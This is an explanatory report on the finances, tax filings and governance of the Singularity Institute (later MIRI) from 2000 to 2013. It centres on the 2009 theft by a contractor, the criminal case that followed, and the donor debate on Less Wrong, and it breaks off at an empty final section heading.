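# Money, theft and transparency at the Singularity Institute, 2000–2013

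## The institute and the records a US charity leaves

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American research charity concerned with machines that might one day outthink people. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. In its early years it relied largely on donations, with much of the money coming from a few wealthy donors. In 2009 it reported that a contractor had taken about $118,800. Outsiders who wanted to know how the institute looked after its funds, before or after that loss, had to rely on tax returns, forum threads, a charity evaluator's notes and the institute's own announcements.

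### Founders, donors and staff

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' footnoted *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Atkinses supplied the first money, and the institute began taking donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. Its original aim was to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such a machine might not share human values. The institute, now called MIRI, says it turned to that problem in the same period.

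In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and bigger donations came soon after. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, matched up to $100,000 in gifts during a fundraiser that ran from December 2005 to February 2006. He joined the institute's board of advisors in the last week of the fundraiser. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference on AI and other emerging technologies, at Stanford University.

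By 2009 the institute was spending its money on research staff, of whom Yudkowsky was the best known, and on the Summit, which had begun charging for registration in 2008. In 2009 it also started a visiting fellows program, which brought in students and other volunteers for a few months at a time. Less Wrong, a community website about human reasoning, started the same year, and Yudkowsky seeded it with his own essays.

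The best short account of the institute's finances is Karnofsky (2011), the notes from interviews that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, held with several of the staff in February 2011. Total spending was around $500,000 a year. The fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, and the Summit made a small profit. Income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000, or between a third and a half. The staff named one other major backer, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, had just matched gifts up to $125,000 in a fundraiser that closed in January 2011.

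The institute's management changed twice in the years that matter most to this report. Tyler Emerson was executive director from 2004 until early 2009, when Michael Vassar took over as president. Vassar announced this to supporters in February 2009 in a post, MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), which mentions that he had an MBA, had worked at a music-licensing firm and had helped arrange the institute's matching funds for 2007. He was in charge when the theft came to light that November. In late 2011 he was starting a medical company and gave up his salary, but kept the title. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) calls him the past president, and the tax return for 2014 lists him as an unpaid director.

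Amy Willey (later Amy Willey Labenz) started as an intern in September 2009. According to Timelines, she uncovered the theft two months later, became chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer in April 2010. She produced the Summits from 2010 to 2012 and left around the end of that period.

Luke Muehlhauser rose just as quickly, from intern in April 2011 to paid researcher at the end of the summer and executive director by November. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled that he had not thought himself good enough to apply even for an unpaid place until Louie Helm, then a volunteer, talked him into it over Skype. Helm joined the payroll at the same time as Muehlhauser, as director of development, responsible for fundraising. Muehlhauser ran the institute until May 2015, when he took a research position at GiveWell, according to *MIRI's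 New Executive Director* (Krakovna, 2015).

In December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organization, bought the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organizations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013. The old tax returns are now listed under that name.

### What a Form 990 shows

Most American charities pay no income tax, but they still file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The full version is Form 990. It lists the charity's income and spending for the year, what it owned and owed at the end of the year, and the pay of directors, officers and key employees, which the form groups as officer compensation. It also separates spending on the charity's mission, called program expenses, from the costs of administration and fundraising. An officer signs the form under penalty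 of perjury. Most states also rely on it to oversee charities, according to the IRS's *Form 990 resources and tools*.

Smaller charities may file Form 990-EZ, which was four pages long in 2008, while the full Form 990 was eleven pages plus schedules. The smallest file only an electronic postcard. The IRS redesigned Form 990 for the 2008 tax year, changing its sections on governance and executive pay, and IRS (2007) promised smaller organizations time to get used to it. The size limits rose steeply for one year and then came down in steps, which the IRS's *Form 990 Series* (2009) set out. Gross receipts here are everything that came in, before subtracting any costs.

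| Tax year | A charity could use the short form if it had | The institute filed |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | gross receipts under $100,000 and assets under $250,000 | Form 990 |
| 2008 | gross receipts under $1 million and assets under $2.5 million | Form 990-EZ |
| 2009 | gross receipts under $500,000 and assets under $1.25 million | Form 990 |
| 2010 | gross receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 | Form 990 |

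Changes in the filing limits may explain why the institute used the short form for 2008, which need not indicate a retreat from disclosure. In 2007 Thiel's gift of $125,000 was enough to put the institute over the limit for the short form. The limit rose far above the institute's receipts in 2008, then fell in 2009, when the institute was over it again with gross receipts of $631,794, according to Willey's figure to GiveWell. The institute could still have filed the long form for 2008 but chose not to. As a result, the return that disclosed the theft was also the institute's first on the redesigned full form.

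The return gives yearly totals, so it does not show individual payments, contracts or bank statements, or who had authority to move money. Its categories can also split up the cost of a single activity. Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a Less Wrong reader's review of the institute's returns for 2002 to 2009, gives the 2007 Summit as an example. The institute reported that the Summit cost $101,577, but the amount was spread across several parts of the form. Reinhart asked the institute to itemize its program expenses in more detail, while acknowledging that the law did not require it.

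According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*, a charity must let anyone inspect its return for three years but may withhold contributors' names and addresses. Reinhart could still identify the donors of many of the large gifts, because the institute's 2009 filing listed major donations for several earlier years. The three-year period for that filing ended long ago, but other organizations keep copies, including the newsroom ProPublica. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* links to returns from 2001 onward but shows extracted figures only from 2010 onward, so anyone who wants the 2009 figures has to open the return itself.

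### Three kinds of checking

Preparing a charity's return and checking it are usually separate jobs. The preparer fills in the return using figures the charity supplies. Accountants do something similar when they compile financial statements, and Sinclair says in *Does Your Nonprofit Need an Audit* that a compilation provides no assurance because the accountant has not verified the data. A review provides somewhat more assurance.

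An independent audit goes further, because an outside accountant examines the financial statements under professional standards, tests a sample of entries against evidence such as invoices and bank records, and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair. California, where the institute had its offices, requires an audit only of charities with gross revenues of $2 million or more, according to the California Registry of Charitable Trusts' *Audit Requirements under the Nonprofit Integrity Act* (2004). The institute's receipts in 2009 were less than a third of that, and its reported revenue from 2010 to 2013 peaked at about $1.7 million. It could still have paid for an audit voluntarily.

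The tax authority's own check is an examination, which the IRS also calls an "audit." The IRS's *Compliance Checks* defines an examination as a review of an organization's books and records, sometimes with questions to third parties, to determine what tax it owes. The IRS's *Charity and nonprofit audits* adds such matters as whether the returns are complete and whether the charity's activities fit its exempt purpose. An examiner might discover a theft by a member of staff, but looking for one is not the main purpose of an examination. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS examined only 0.81 percent of charities in 2011 and 0.71 percent in 2013.

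So the rules allowed a charity of the institute's size to go for years without any outsider testing its figures. Internal controls, the routines an organization uses to prevent or detect error and theft, protected the charity's money day to day.

In a hypothetical charity, one bookkeeper pays the bills and also reconciles the accounts by comparing the charity's ledger with the bank's monthly statement. The bookkeeper sends $900 to a personal account and records it in the ledger as conference supplies. The bank statement shows where the money went, but only the bookkeeper opens it. At the end of the year the $900 is included in program expenses, the return adds up, and a donor who reads it sees a charity spending money on its mission.

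If the statement goes to a board member instead, the payment still leaves the account, but within a month the board member sees a transfer to an individual with no matching invoice. If every payment also needs a second person's approval, the money may never leave. Accountants call this division of tasks separation of duties. It takes little effort in a big organization but is awkward in a tiny one, where only one person may know how to run the accounts and everyone else is a friend or a volunteer with other things to do.

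Internal controls came up early in the discussion of the institute's loss, when a commenter under Reinhart's review wrote that "one failure of internal controls is nontrivial evidence of future ones." That seems right if the same routines stay in place, but the evidence is weaker if the institute changed them. A donor deciding whether to give in 2011 therefore had as much reason to ask about any changes as about the theft.

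### Who produced the evidence, and what they wanted

The tax filings are the most reliable source because a false return carries legal risk, but the institute reported the figures itself. A charity that depends on donations also knows that donors read its return, so when the rules allow a choice of category, it has some reason to pick the one that looks better.

Reinhart had no affiliation with the institute and had never given it money, but he had already pledged to pay for someone's place at one of its training camps. By the end of his review he had decided to donate more. He told his readers all this. Some of his facts came from the institute's own people, including the size of Thiel's gift in 2006 and Yudkowsky's explanation of an odd salary figure, so his review is only partly an outside check. It appeared on Less Wrong, which the institute had founded, and Helm used the comments to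 recruit helpers for fundraising. The same thread also included some of the sharpest public criticism of how the institute had handled the theft.

GiveWell was more independent of the institute. It advised donors on where to give and had no obvious stake in the institute's success, though it had a reputation for rigor to protect and preferred other charities. (Muehlhauser moved there three years after Karnofsky published an essay, in May 2012, on why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute.) The 2011 interview is weaker evidence than its origin suggests, because Willey and Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows program, commented on the notes and corrected them before publication, and Karnofsky left most of the financial figures as the rough estimates that staff had given in conversation. The exception is the $631,794, which Willey emailed afterwards.

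The institute's own statements are the only source for much of what went on inside it, and they often came with a request for money. The December 2012 newsletter thanks Vassar and Willey for the Summit, then turns immediately to a fundraiser with $115,000 in matching funds. Muehlhauser introduced his video answers with a remark about the importance of transparency, and in them he repeatedly invited viewers to work for him. The statements may still be true, and an insider's admission against the institute's interest deserves more weight than the institute's praise of itself. The old web pages also need some care because someone has edited them. Vassar's February 2009 post now uses the name MIRI throughout, although the institute didn't adopt that name until four years after the post.

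Later chronologies are more useful for dates and job titles than for disputed facts. Timelines, for instance, quotes a description of the 2009 theft as the work of a contractor, then a few lines later attributes it to two former employees.

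## What the tax filings for 2002 to 2009 show

In April 2011 the pseudonymous writer Gwern posted an analysis of the Girl Scouts' finances on Less Wrong and encouraged readers to look up charities' tax returns. Brandon Reinhart almost immediately did so for the institute. He posted *SIAI Fundraising* (2011) on 25 April and had replaced it with the fuller *SIAI—An Examination* by 2 May. Together they cover eight returns, for 2002 to 2009.

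### How Reinhart worked

Reinhart had read about the institute's visiting fellows program and training camps, and he looked at the filings to decide whether to give more than the camp place he had already pledged. He told his readers that he was an outsider, but he was sympathetic to the institute. The first version ended with ideas for volunteer "task forces" that would raise money for the institute by applying for grants, selling software or winning prizes.

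His method was simple enough for anyone to repeat. He downloaded the returns from two free archives, GuideStar and the Foundation Center, and copied the figures into a public spreadsheet. He calculated each year's closing balance and compared it with the one on the return and with the next year's opening balance. He had not worked with such documents before and called them "somewhat hairy." Next to both discrepancies he found, he wrote "Someone else please verify."

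Yudkowsky pointed out that Reinhart had counted the same money in two parts of the form, so his pay figures included a large extra payment that never happened. One reader asked Reinhart whether he had any ties to the institute, and another asked him to explain what the institute was. In the first version, Reinhart also wrote that Yudkowsky and Vassar reported working 60 hours a week. He dropped this from the revised version, and the comments below it mention that the 2009 return lists 40 hours for Vassar. Gwern, who had skimmed the returns, saw no other errors.

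This was still a light check. The revision dropped the question marks after "Filing Error 1" and "Filing Error 2", but Reinhart's account of both stayed much the same. He also had no returns for 2000 and 2001 and left those rows of the spreadsheet empty. Both returns are now available through MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, which also lists reports by outside accountants. The earliest one listed covers 2012, and the last return Reinhart examined was for 2009.

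In December 2011 he announced that an update with the 2010 figures would be ready by the end of the week, and the announcement is still at the top of the page.

### Income, spending and reserves

According to Reinhart, the institute took in more than it spent in every year except 2008. He showed most of the yearly totals in charts, so the table below combines amounts from his text with figures from other sources. Income for 2008 and 2009 comes from Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011), a Less Wrong post that compared the institute with a similar research group at Oxford. The 2010 figures, included for comparison, come from ProPublica.

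| Year | Income and spending | Balance at year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Surplus | Under $32,450 |
| 2003 | Surplus | Under $32,450 |
| 2004 | Surplus | $32,450 |
| 2005 | Surplus of about $62,700, after correction | $95,105, after correction |
| 2006 | Surplus | Over $95,105 |
| 2007 | Surplus | At least about $250,000 |
| 2008 | Income $426,000, spending at least about $509,000 | At least about $169,600 |
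| 2009 | Income $628,000, spending between about $509,000 and $628,000, leaving out the theft | About $169,600 |
| 2010 | Income $914,898, spending $644,669 | $439,831 |

Several of these entries are estimates. The institute ended 2010 with $439,831 after a surplus of $270,229, so it should have started the year with about $169,600. Reinhart says in his first version that assets would have grown in 2009 if not for the theft. The surplus before the theft was therefore at most the $118,803 lost, so the institute spent at least $509,000 that year. Reinhart also thought the institute had spent more in 2008 than in 2009. If he was right, it spent at least $83,000 more than it took in during 2008.

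He explained the 2008 deficit as the institute spending down its surplus from 2007, which is common in small charities. A charity that receives $100,000 in December and spends it the following spring reports a surplus in the first year and a deficit in the second, even though it did what the donor wanted. The estimates fit this explanation, because the institute still had at least about $169,600 at the end of 2008 and was in no immediate danger of running out. But they can't establish that anyone planned the deficit. The institute filed the short form for 2008, so the only year in which it ran a deficit is also one of the years with the least detail.

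Still, the reserves of $169,600 would have lasted only three or four months at the 2009 rate of spending. Without the theft, the institute would have had about $288,000, enough for roughly six months. Reinhart thought a year's spending would be a reasonable goal, partly to protect against a bad year for donations and partly so that the institute could hire a good researcher when it had the chance.

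According to ProPublica's figures, the institute first held more than a year's spending at the end of 2013. Its balance at the end of 2010 equaled about eight months of that year's spending. A year later it equaled five months, because spending had risen to $955,744 while the balance hardly changed.

### Two errors in the returns

The first of the two errors is trivial. The closing balance on the 2004 return is $32,445.76, but Reinhart calculated that it should have been $32,450.41. The difference is $4.65, although he gives it as $4.86 in both versions. The balance sheet on the same return repeats the wrong total, so he couldn't tell where the mistake came from. The next return starts from the right figure.

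The second error is much bigger. Going by the 2005 return, the institute should have started 2006 with $165,284. The 2006 return gives an opening balance of $95,105, which is $70,179 less.

Reinhart's explanation was that the institute had left some of its program expenses out of the main accounts for 2005. He found an estimate of $72,000 in the part of that year's return where a charity describes its programs and their costs. If most of that was left out of the main accounts, the closing balance would be too high by about the size of the discrepancy.

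This is probably what happened, but the two figures differ by $1,821. Reinhart had also just learned from his mistake about Yudkowsky's pay that the totals in the program section don't feed into the main accounts, at least on the 2009 return. A near match between the two parts of the form therefore suggests this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

He added that the money "is not missing," because later returns continue from the lower balance. This shows that the institute kept to the figure of $95,105, but finding out what the $70,179 paid for would require invoices or bank statements. Nothing in the returns suggests that anyone stole the money.

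The wrong closing balance made it look as if the institute had added about $132,800 to its funds in 2005, when the real increase was about $62,700. Anyone who compared the closing balance with the bank statements before the return was filed would probably have noticed a difference that large.

### A few large donors

Donations rose sharply from 2006 onward, mainly because the institute had found some large donors. In 2007 Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Their combined $323,000 made up most of that year's donations and was equal to about three quarters of the institute's total income in 2008.

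The first version warned that the institute would have to cut back if it lost any major donor. Reinhart wanted the institute's work to cost more than any one person gave in a year and to be able to continue without that person. In 2007 Thiel gave only slightly more than Zahra, so the institute depended more on a small group than on one man. By early 2011, when Karnofsky interviewed the staff, Thiel was providing between a third and a half of its income.

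Reinhart's list of donors is incomplete. He left out gifts under $5,000, so small donors appear only in the yearly totals. For 2010 he relied on the institute's donor page, which Michael Anissimov of the institute had compiled by going through thousands of PayPal records. Anissimov said in the comments that the records mixed Summit payments with donations, so he had to pick out the donations by eye. One reader complained that his $1,000 was missing from the page, then remembered that he had arranged for it to be listed under someone else's name or anonymously.

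The PayPal records are also some evidence of how the institute kept its books. A charity has to report gifts and conference income separately, and sorting them by hand years later is slow and easy to get wrong. But Anissimov was compiling a page of thanks, and the institute may have had a better method for its tax returns.

Reinhart predicted that 2010 would be the institute's best year yet for donations, and he was right. They rose from $432,139 in 2009 to $756,002. He also expected the institute to have a broader base of donors but still to need the big ones. What the staff told Karnofsky about Thiel fits the prediction that it would still need big donors. The total on the return doesn't show whether the base broadened, since a few larger checks could raise the total as much as hundreds of small ones.

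### The Singularity Summit

The Summit was the institute's only program that earned its own income. According to Reinhart, this income first appeared on the 2007 return, a year before the institute started charging for registration and accepting sponsors. He did not explain what the 2007 income was.

Costs rose every year from $101,577 in 2007, and by his account income kept pace. In 2009, when the Summit moved to New York, it brought in $194,686, nearly a third of the institute's income.

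It is harder to say whether the Summit made money. In April 2011 Reinhart wrote that it was "roughly breaking even." A week later he wrote that it had produced a surplus in 2010 and called this "a significant achievement." He didn't have the 2010 return yet, so he most likely learned of the surplus from the institute, whose staff had also told Karnofsky that the Summit made a small profit.

The 2010 return shows program income of $158,891, lower than the year before. If the Summit became profitable that year, it was probably because it cost less to run. One saving, according to a commenter, was that people got their food and coffee at a nearby bakery because the hotel's catering was more expensive.

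A conference can appear to break even and still use up a charity's money. Employees spend months finding speakers and selling tickets, and if the tax return lists their pay under salaries, it won't appear as a cost of the event. Reinhart acknowledged that the Summit might have such administrative costs, but he described its benefits as "effectively free." That is true only if those costs were small or he had already counted them.

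### Was the money well spent?

Reinhart had assumed that the institute was losing money, that the Summit was too (he had some experience of conferences in the games industry), that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000, and that most of the money came from small donors. He concluded that all four assumptions were wrong. Three of the corrections were pleasant surprises or close to neutral, but the reliance on large donors worried him.

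This may help explain the most generous line in his review: "Overall, the allocation of funds strikes me as highly efficient." He based this judgment on growing assets, a Summit that covered its own costs, and officer compensation that had fallen while the programs expanded. He also noted that the institute seemed to have spent less in 2009 than in 2008, yet had held a bigger Summit and started the visiting fellows program.

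Most of this is evidence that the institute was solvent and careful with money. Tax returns are fairly good for judging that, because they show whether a charity lives within its income, how long it could survive without donations, and roughly how much goes to its staff. Efficiency also depends on what the money achieves, and the returns contain little about that beyond the charity's own list of activities. The growth in assets, which Reinhart took as a sign that the institute used its funds well, is ambiguous, because a charity's assets would also grow if it couldn't find useful ways to spend its donations.

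The comparison between 2008 and 2009 comes closest to a real test because it relates activity to cost. But a larger conference isn't necessarily more useful, and volunteers, whose time doesn't appear in the accounts, may have done some of the extra work.

Reinhart wrote that tax documents "can only tell us so much," and asked how donors would be able to verify the value of the institute's research in later years. He also compiled a list of papers, talks and events, much of it from the institute's own material, but didn't try to judge their quality.

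That September, Sotala was trying to choose between the institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research group that also worked on risks from advanced technology, so he compared what each had produced from 2008 to 2010. The Oxford group's report highlighted 22 journal articles and also mentioned 34 book chapters. The Singularity Institute had 15 papers, with a total of one citation on Google Scholar.

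The two groups had similar budgets. A commenter estimated that the Oxford group had about $711,000 for the year to September 2009 by doubling its donations figure, while the institute's income for 2009 was $628,000. Sotala concluded that the Oxford group's record was "a lot more impressive overall," though he thought its work was less focused on AI.

Sotala acknowledged that his count was rough. Papers from 2010 had hardly had time to collect citations. He also left out the institute's most unusual products, Less Wrong and Yudkowsky's series of essays there, because people don't cite websites the way they cite papers. Less Wrong had had more than a million visitors by the end of 2010, and the essays were about a million words long. Sotala thought the essays might matter more than all the papers from both groups combined, but he had no way to measure that.

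Commenters also pointed out that several of the Oxford researchers worked on subjects that had little to do with catastrophic risks, so their papers arguably shouldn't count. Another reader objected to Sotala's list of the institute's 27 visiting fellows, because having visitors is an input and the fellows could all have been idle. An employee of the institute replied that the two groups complemented each other, and praised the output of both.

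The tax returns do not show whether the institute was "highly efficient". It took in almost $2 million from 2008 to 2010, or about $131,000 for each of its 15 papers. That sounds very expensive, but the same money also paid for three Summits, the fellows program and Yudkowsky's essays. Any judgment of the institute's efficiency therefore depends almost entirely on what one thinks those were worth.

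### Four suggestions and a donation

Reinhart ended by suggesting that the institute report its program expenses in more detail, build up its savings, periodically tell donors what Yudkowsky and the other researchers were working on, and consider moving somewhere cheaper.

Readers had already argued about the last of these under the first version. Someone asked, half joking, why the institute didn't move to Thailand and save the world from there. Another commenter answered that the staff needed to meet donors, collaborators and journalists in the United States, and that flights would cost more than the institute would save. In a later, less friendly exchange, a critic argued that the institute mainly produced essays, which people can write anywhere, and that a donor like Thiel could afford a plane ticket.

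Gwern disagreed, and pointed to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, which had moved from Florida to San Francisco and started receiving multimillion-dollar gifts within a year or two. He doubted that Thiel would have supported the institute if it had stayed in Atlanta. One example doesn't prove that the move caused the gifts, but the institute's large donations also began after it moved to the Bay Area. Because the institute relied on so few people, staying where rent was lower could have cost it more in donations than it saved.

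Reinhart's suggestion to report on research would have cost almost nothing to follow and would have addressed the biggest gap in his review. He also listed things donors could find out for themselves, such as whether the institute had a plan for its research problems and what it would do first with more money. A reader of the first version had asked a similar question, wanting to know which particular people the institute would hire if it had the money. Plans for new money matter more to a new donor than the average value of past spending, because the next $1,000 may go to something quite different from the last.

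Reinhart decided to donate without waiting for the answers. He wrote that he would give more than he had already pledged, but that he had to agree on the amount with his wife first.

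## The money taken by a contractor in 2009

Reinhart already knew when he decided to donate that the institute had lost almost $119,000 in 2009. His review covers the loss in two sentences, giving the amount and mentioning that the institute was trying to recover the money through the courts. Most of the other details come from answers to readers who asked for more in the comments, and some of those answers included phrases like "as far as I know".

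### The arrest and the two amounts

Willey uncovered the theft in November 2009, and police made an arrest in December. A reader of *SIAI Fundraising* found a short notice about the case, dated 10 December and apparently from a newspaper's police log. It put the institute's loss at $51,000 and listed charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy.

Embezzlement means stealing money one has legitimate access to, which fits the later accounts. The conspiracy charge is harder to explain, because a conspiracy takes at least two people and the institute reported only one contractor. Timelines attributes the theft to two former employees at one point, so there may have been a second suspect. But prosecutors often change or drop the charges on which police arrest someone, and nobody in the discussion knew which charges had reached court.

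Vassar emailed supporters about the theft the same month. A reader who remembered the email wasn't sure whether it had gone only to donors or also to newsletter subscribers. The reader recalled Vassar writing that someone the institute trusted had taken advantage of that trust, that pending legal action limited what he could say, and that people could write to him with questions. So at least some donors heard about the theft within weeks of its discovery, more than a year before Reinhart wrote about it. The reader's summary doesn't include an amount.

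The institute reported a "misappropriation of assets, by a contractor" on its tax return for 2009. Reinhart gives the sum as $118,803 in both versions of his review. A commenter quoted what seems to be an earlier wording of the first version that gives $118,802. The difference probably comes from rounding or a typing error.

No one has explained the gap between $51,000 and $118,803. The reader who found the police notice guessed that the institute had discovered more missing money after the arrest. That seems the most likely explanation, since the arrest came soon after the discovery and going through a year of bank records takes time. But the police may have counted only the payments they could already prove, or only the share they attributed to one of two suspects.

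### How one contractor could take so much

One reader asked whether it had been a mistake to trust a contractor with access to more than $100,000, and whether the institute still did that. The reply is the best available account of how the theft was possible. As far as the respondent knew, only that contractor had that kind of access to the institute's money. The job required it, but "obviously the financial controls on that access were not sufficient." The reply is hedged, but it is more believable because the respondent seemed to have inside knowledge of the institute and was admitting a failure.

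No one explained how the contractor took the money, how Willey noticed, or when the first payment took place. The contractor could have written checks, transferred money online or paid invoices for work that nobody had done.

The contractor's access wasn't strange, since somebody at a small charity has to pay the bills. But nobody else seems to have read the bank statements regularly.

Regular checks might have limited the loss. If the contractor took equal amounts each month from January to November 2009, the loss was about $10,800 a month, at a time when the whole institute was spending between $42,000 and $52,000 a month. A board member who read each bank statement would probably have asked about it after a month or two, when the loss was between $11,000 and $22,000. If the contractor took everything within a few weeks, a monthly check would have helped much less, and the institute would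 have needed a rule that a second person approve every large payment.

### What the loss meant for the budget

The loss equaled 19 percent of the institute's income in 2009 and more than a quarter of its donations. It was almost as much as Thiel had given in 2007 and would have paid for the visiting fellows program for nearly eight months. The institute ended the year with about 41 percent less in reserve than it would otherwise have had.

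In 2010 the institute ran a surplus of more than twice what it had lost, mainly because donations rose sharply. Vassar's email evidently didn't scare off donors as a group, though some recipients may have stopped giving while others gave more, which a yearly total can't show.

### The criminal case

Reinhart's remark about "legal restitution" led one reader to assume that the institute was suing the contractor and to ask for a copy of the complaint, since civil complaints are normally public. Someone answered that it was a criminal case. The earlier wording of Reinhart's draft mentioned a "suit" to seek restitution, which may have added to the confusion. A criminal court can also order a convicted person to repay the victim, so the institute could have been seeking its money back without suing.

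A commenter under the revised review, *SIAI*, said the institute had pursued criminal charges instead of a civil suit because it wanted an internal reputation that would deter anyone else from trying the same thing.

This makes some sense, since a criminal record is more frightening than a lawsuit. But deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. An employee who knows that nobody reads the bank statements might steal anyway, so the prosecution could supplement better checks but not replace them.

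A second reason to prosecute was to protect other charities. It came up in July 2012 in the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), his response to Karnofsky's critical essay. A commenter who was apparently on the board had looked up embezzlement online after the theft and read that people who steal from charities typically go through many of them before one reports and prosecutes them. The commenter gave no source for this pattern, but the reasoning holds even if it is only fairly common. A private settlement might have recovered more money for the institute but left the next employer with no warning.

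Cost may also have mattered, although neither commenter mentioned it. To sue, the institute would have had to pay lawyers out of its small reserves, and the contractor might no longer have had the money. The state pays for a prosecution, but the victim doesn't control the timing or any deal with the defendant. The prosecutor also has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not.

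The case was still in criminal court in spring 2011, and the institute had recovered little of the money. When Muehlhauser became executive director late that year, he invited questions on Less Wrong, and the answer about the theft was that the institute had recovered some of the money. The court date "that concerns most of the money" was set for January 2012, about 25 months after the arrest. That phrase suggests the courts were dealing with the money in more than one part, which could mean a second defendant or one defendant and two sets of payments.

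There is little record of the case after this point. Muehlhauser didn't mention the theft in the video answers he recorded that December, though he apologized for not getting to every question. Some time later, a reader noticed the contractor's name on another organization's advisory board and wondered whether a court had cleared the contractor. Others replied that the board had more than a thousand members and that joining required little more than agreeing to be listed on a website. One of them remembered Muehlhauser saying that the case was due for trial, but none of them knew the outcome.

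Neither Muehlhauser's answers nor these later comments mention a verdict, plea or dismissal, or cite a court file. The contractor's guilt is therefore best treated as alleged, although the institute reported the theft to the tax authority as fact.

The later tax returns don't show how much money the institute recovered either. ProPublica lists no "other revenue" for the institute from 2010 to 2012, and $3,079 in 2013. But the institute had recovered some money by late 2011, so it must either have received that money before the end of 2009 or recorded it elsewhere, perhaps as a donation or a reduction in expenses.

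The institute did not add a large repayment directly to its reserves in 2011, 2012 or 2013. That would have made its balance rise by more than the year's surplus, or fall by less than its deficit. In 2011 the balance fell by exactly the amount of the deficit. In 2012 it rose by $2,000 more than the surplus, and in 2013 by $5,609 more. Any large repayment in those years would have to be recorded under one of the ordinary categories of income or spending.

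### Should a rationality group have seen it coming?

The theft got little attention at first. Readers of Reinhart's draft discussed Yudkowsky's pay far more, and one was surprised that nobody had mentioned the theft. Serious argument about it began in May, under the revised review.

One critic called it "totally embarrassing" that a group trying to protect humanity from disaster had failed to protect itself from such an ordinary risk. Somebody asked why it was embarrassing. People don't usually think less of an earthquake expert's work because the expert had a bicycle stolen.

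The critic had two answers. One was that the institute needed money for its work, so anyone who believed that this work made human extinction less likely should also believe that the theft made it more likely. That is true, but the same is true of money spent on an overpriced hotel. It is a reason to take the loss more seriously, but it isn't evidence about the institute's judgment.

The better answer was that the institute also taught people how to think, through Less Wrong and its training camps, and presented these methods as useful for everyday goals as well as for AI. If the methods work, the people who teach them should get some benefit from them in running their own office. The critic thought that a theft of more than $100,000 from a small charity "very likely represents a failure of thinking," but admitted that the details might change that judgment.

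Another reader suggested that it might have been a failure of imagination, because careful reasoning helps people choose between the possibilities they have thought of but can't lead them to one that never occurred to them. Someone else was reminded of Apollo 1, the spacecraft in which three astronauts died in a fire during a launch pad test in 1967. In a film about the disaster, an astronaut tells a Senate hearing that everyone had worried about a fire in space and no one had imagined one on the ground.

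Embezzlement takes no imagination to foresee, so it doesn't compare very well to the dangers the institute's staff studied, which were decades away.

Most likely everyone knew in principle that a contractor could steal, and nobody had the job of checking. Vassar's email emphasizes trust, which also suggests this.

So the critic was partly right. The staff's interest in good reasoning hadn't led them to take an ordinary precaution, which counts against the idea that such an interest reliably makes people better at practical tasks. But one theft at an office with a handful of staff is better evidence about its management than about its teaching. The critic had also called the risk "extremely common", and the more often well-run organizations suffer such thefts, the less one theft shows about any of them.

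The same critic suspected the institute of holding back information because it was embarrassing, and asked for the police report, the contractor's name and the contract. The suspicion was only partly fair, since the board had chosen to tell supporters about the theft. The institute also had good reasons not to name someone whom no court had convicted. But it could have explained much earlier, without naming anyone, how the access worked and what it had changed. Donors got that explanation only when they asked in the comments.

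### Could someone steal the research too?

Another commenter was more worried about the institute's research. They argued that if a contractor could take money from a bank account, someone could take computer code almost as easily, and that losing the code for a powerful AI might be far more dangerous. They wanted donors to demand security as strict as biosafety level 4, the standard for laboratories that handle the deadliest viruses. Readers voted down an early version of the comment, but several found the rewritten one reasonable.

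The commenter who saw one failure of controls as evidence of future failures argued that donors should still look at each part of the institute separately. The commenter put Yudkowsky's AI work with Marcello Herreshoff in a different "box" from the Summit and the fellows program, and said people usually complained that Yudkowsky was too secretive about it rather than too careless.

Independent evidence supports this. A member of a group working on decision theory (the study of how to make rational choices) complained under Reinhart's first draft that Yudkowsky liked secrecy "way too much" and that the group missed out on his input because its discussions were open. In his video answers, Muehlhauser compared instructions for building dangerous AI to instructions for making a lethal airborne virus, and said that neither should be published.

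But this caution is about what to tell outsiders, and the contractor was an insider. A research group can refuse to publish anything and still let a trusted colleague copy all its files. Having only two people doing the research reduced that risk. However, the same president and board were responsible for both the money and the research, and if they trusted people too easily with one, they might have done so with the other.

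A commenter with no ties to the institute was at least 95 percent confident that it would guard code much more strictly than money. The evidence was a document for would-be AI programmers, already obsolete by then, which set out stricter procedures for handling AI code. People probably take more care with things they consider dangerous. But an outsider could not know whether anyone followed the procedures, and the institute presumably hadn't planned to be careless with its money either.

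The best reply was that there was not yet much to steal. The institute wasn't building an AI and didn't expect to start soon. That December, Muehlhauser estimated that it had enough ideas for 30 to 40 papers, but they were still scattered across blog posts, emails and people's heads. Expensive laboratory-grade security would have protected very little. One reader thought secrecy would do harm, because other well-meaning researchers would take it as a sign of bad intentions and refuse to cooperate.

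That reply would stop working if the research succeeded. When Muehlhauser invited questions in late 2011, a reader asked how the institute kept important insights from leaking through espionage or carelessness. Muehlhauser did not address the question in the video.

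## Whether the loss had to be reported, and how it compares with other charities

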